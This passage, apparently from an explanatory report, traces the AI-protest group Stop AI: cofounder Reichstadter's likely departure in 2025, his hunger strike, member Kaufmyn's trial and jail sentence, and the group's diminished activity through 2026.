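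Reichstadter most likely left the group in August 2025. Morgan, who had interviewed him, says he left that month amid internal disputes. This fits with his beginning a hunger strike alone outside Anthropic on 1 September and with Morgan finding him recruiting people independently some months later. He may have resigned during an argument and the group later described this as a removal, or the group may have voted him out. His arrest at OpenAI in December cannot have been the reason because it came too late, and nothing in the reports links his departure to the 2024 post about bullets.

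If August is right, the two founders left about three months apart. Stop AI expelled one after an alleged assault, while the other, Reichstadter, had quarrelled with his colleagues but is not accused of violence. The group mentioned both removals in one sentence four days after a firebombing, which made them look like parts of a single clean-up. This helped its current leaders but was unfair to Reichstadter.

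It is also hard to reconcile with what happened at Kaufmyn's trial. Reichstadter stood beside her on the steps of City Hall and spoke at the press conference, at times close to tears. Gazetteer SF took him to be affiliated with the group. The simplest explanation is that they were still co-defendants and friends. KQED had listed them together as awaiting trial in December. Someone who leaves an organisation can still support a former colleague in court. But Stop AI had publicly said that it removed him, so when it let him speak at its own event, it needed to say in what capacity he was there. If the group doesn't make this clear, reporters will keep describing him as a member, and it will share responsibility for what he says.

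### Activity up to December 2026

Stop AI kept going, but on a small scale. When Morgan visited San Francisco in early 2026, she planned to attend a protest at OpenAI's headquarters, but the group had cancelled it. In April, Sizemore said the group was still focused on protests at AI companies in the city, while some members were anxious about being associated with the attack on Altman's home. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Gazetteer SF was the only invited news outlet that came to the press conference. It found the group's online presence meagre and its organisers hard to reach. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday.

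A jury convicted Kaufmyn and the judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, ynet reported. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she began her term on 14 August but gives its length as seven days, the time she had expected to serve. Her sentence for blocking a door brought Stop AI attention from as far away as Israel, which the vigil and the press conference had not. The founders had wanted this kind of publicity when they started the group.

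Much less is known about what Stop AI did in the autumn. Pho's December report describes a person on hunger strike, as Reichstadter had been earlier, after leaving the group he founded.
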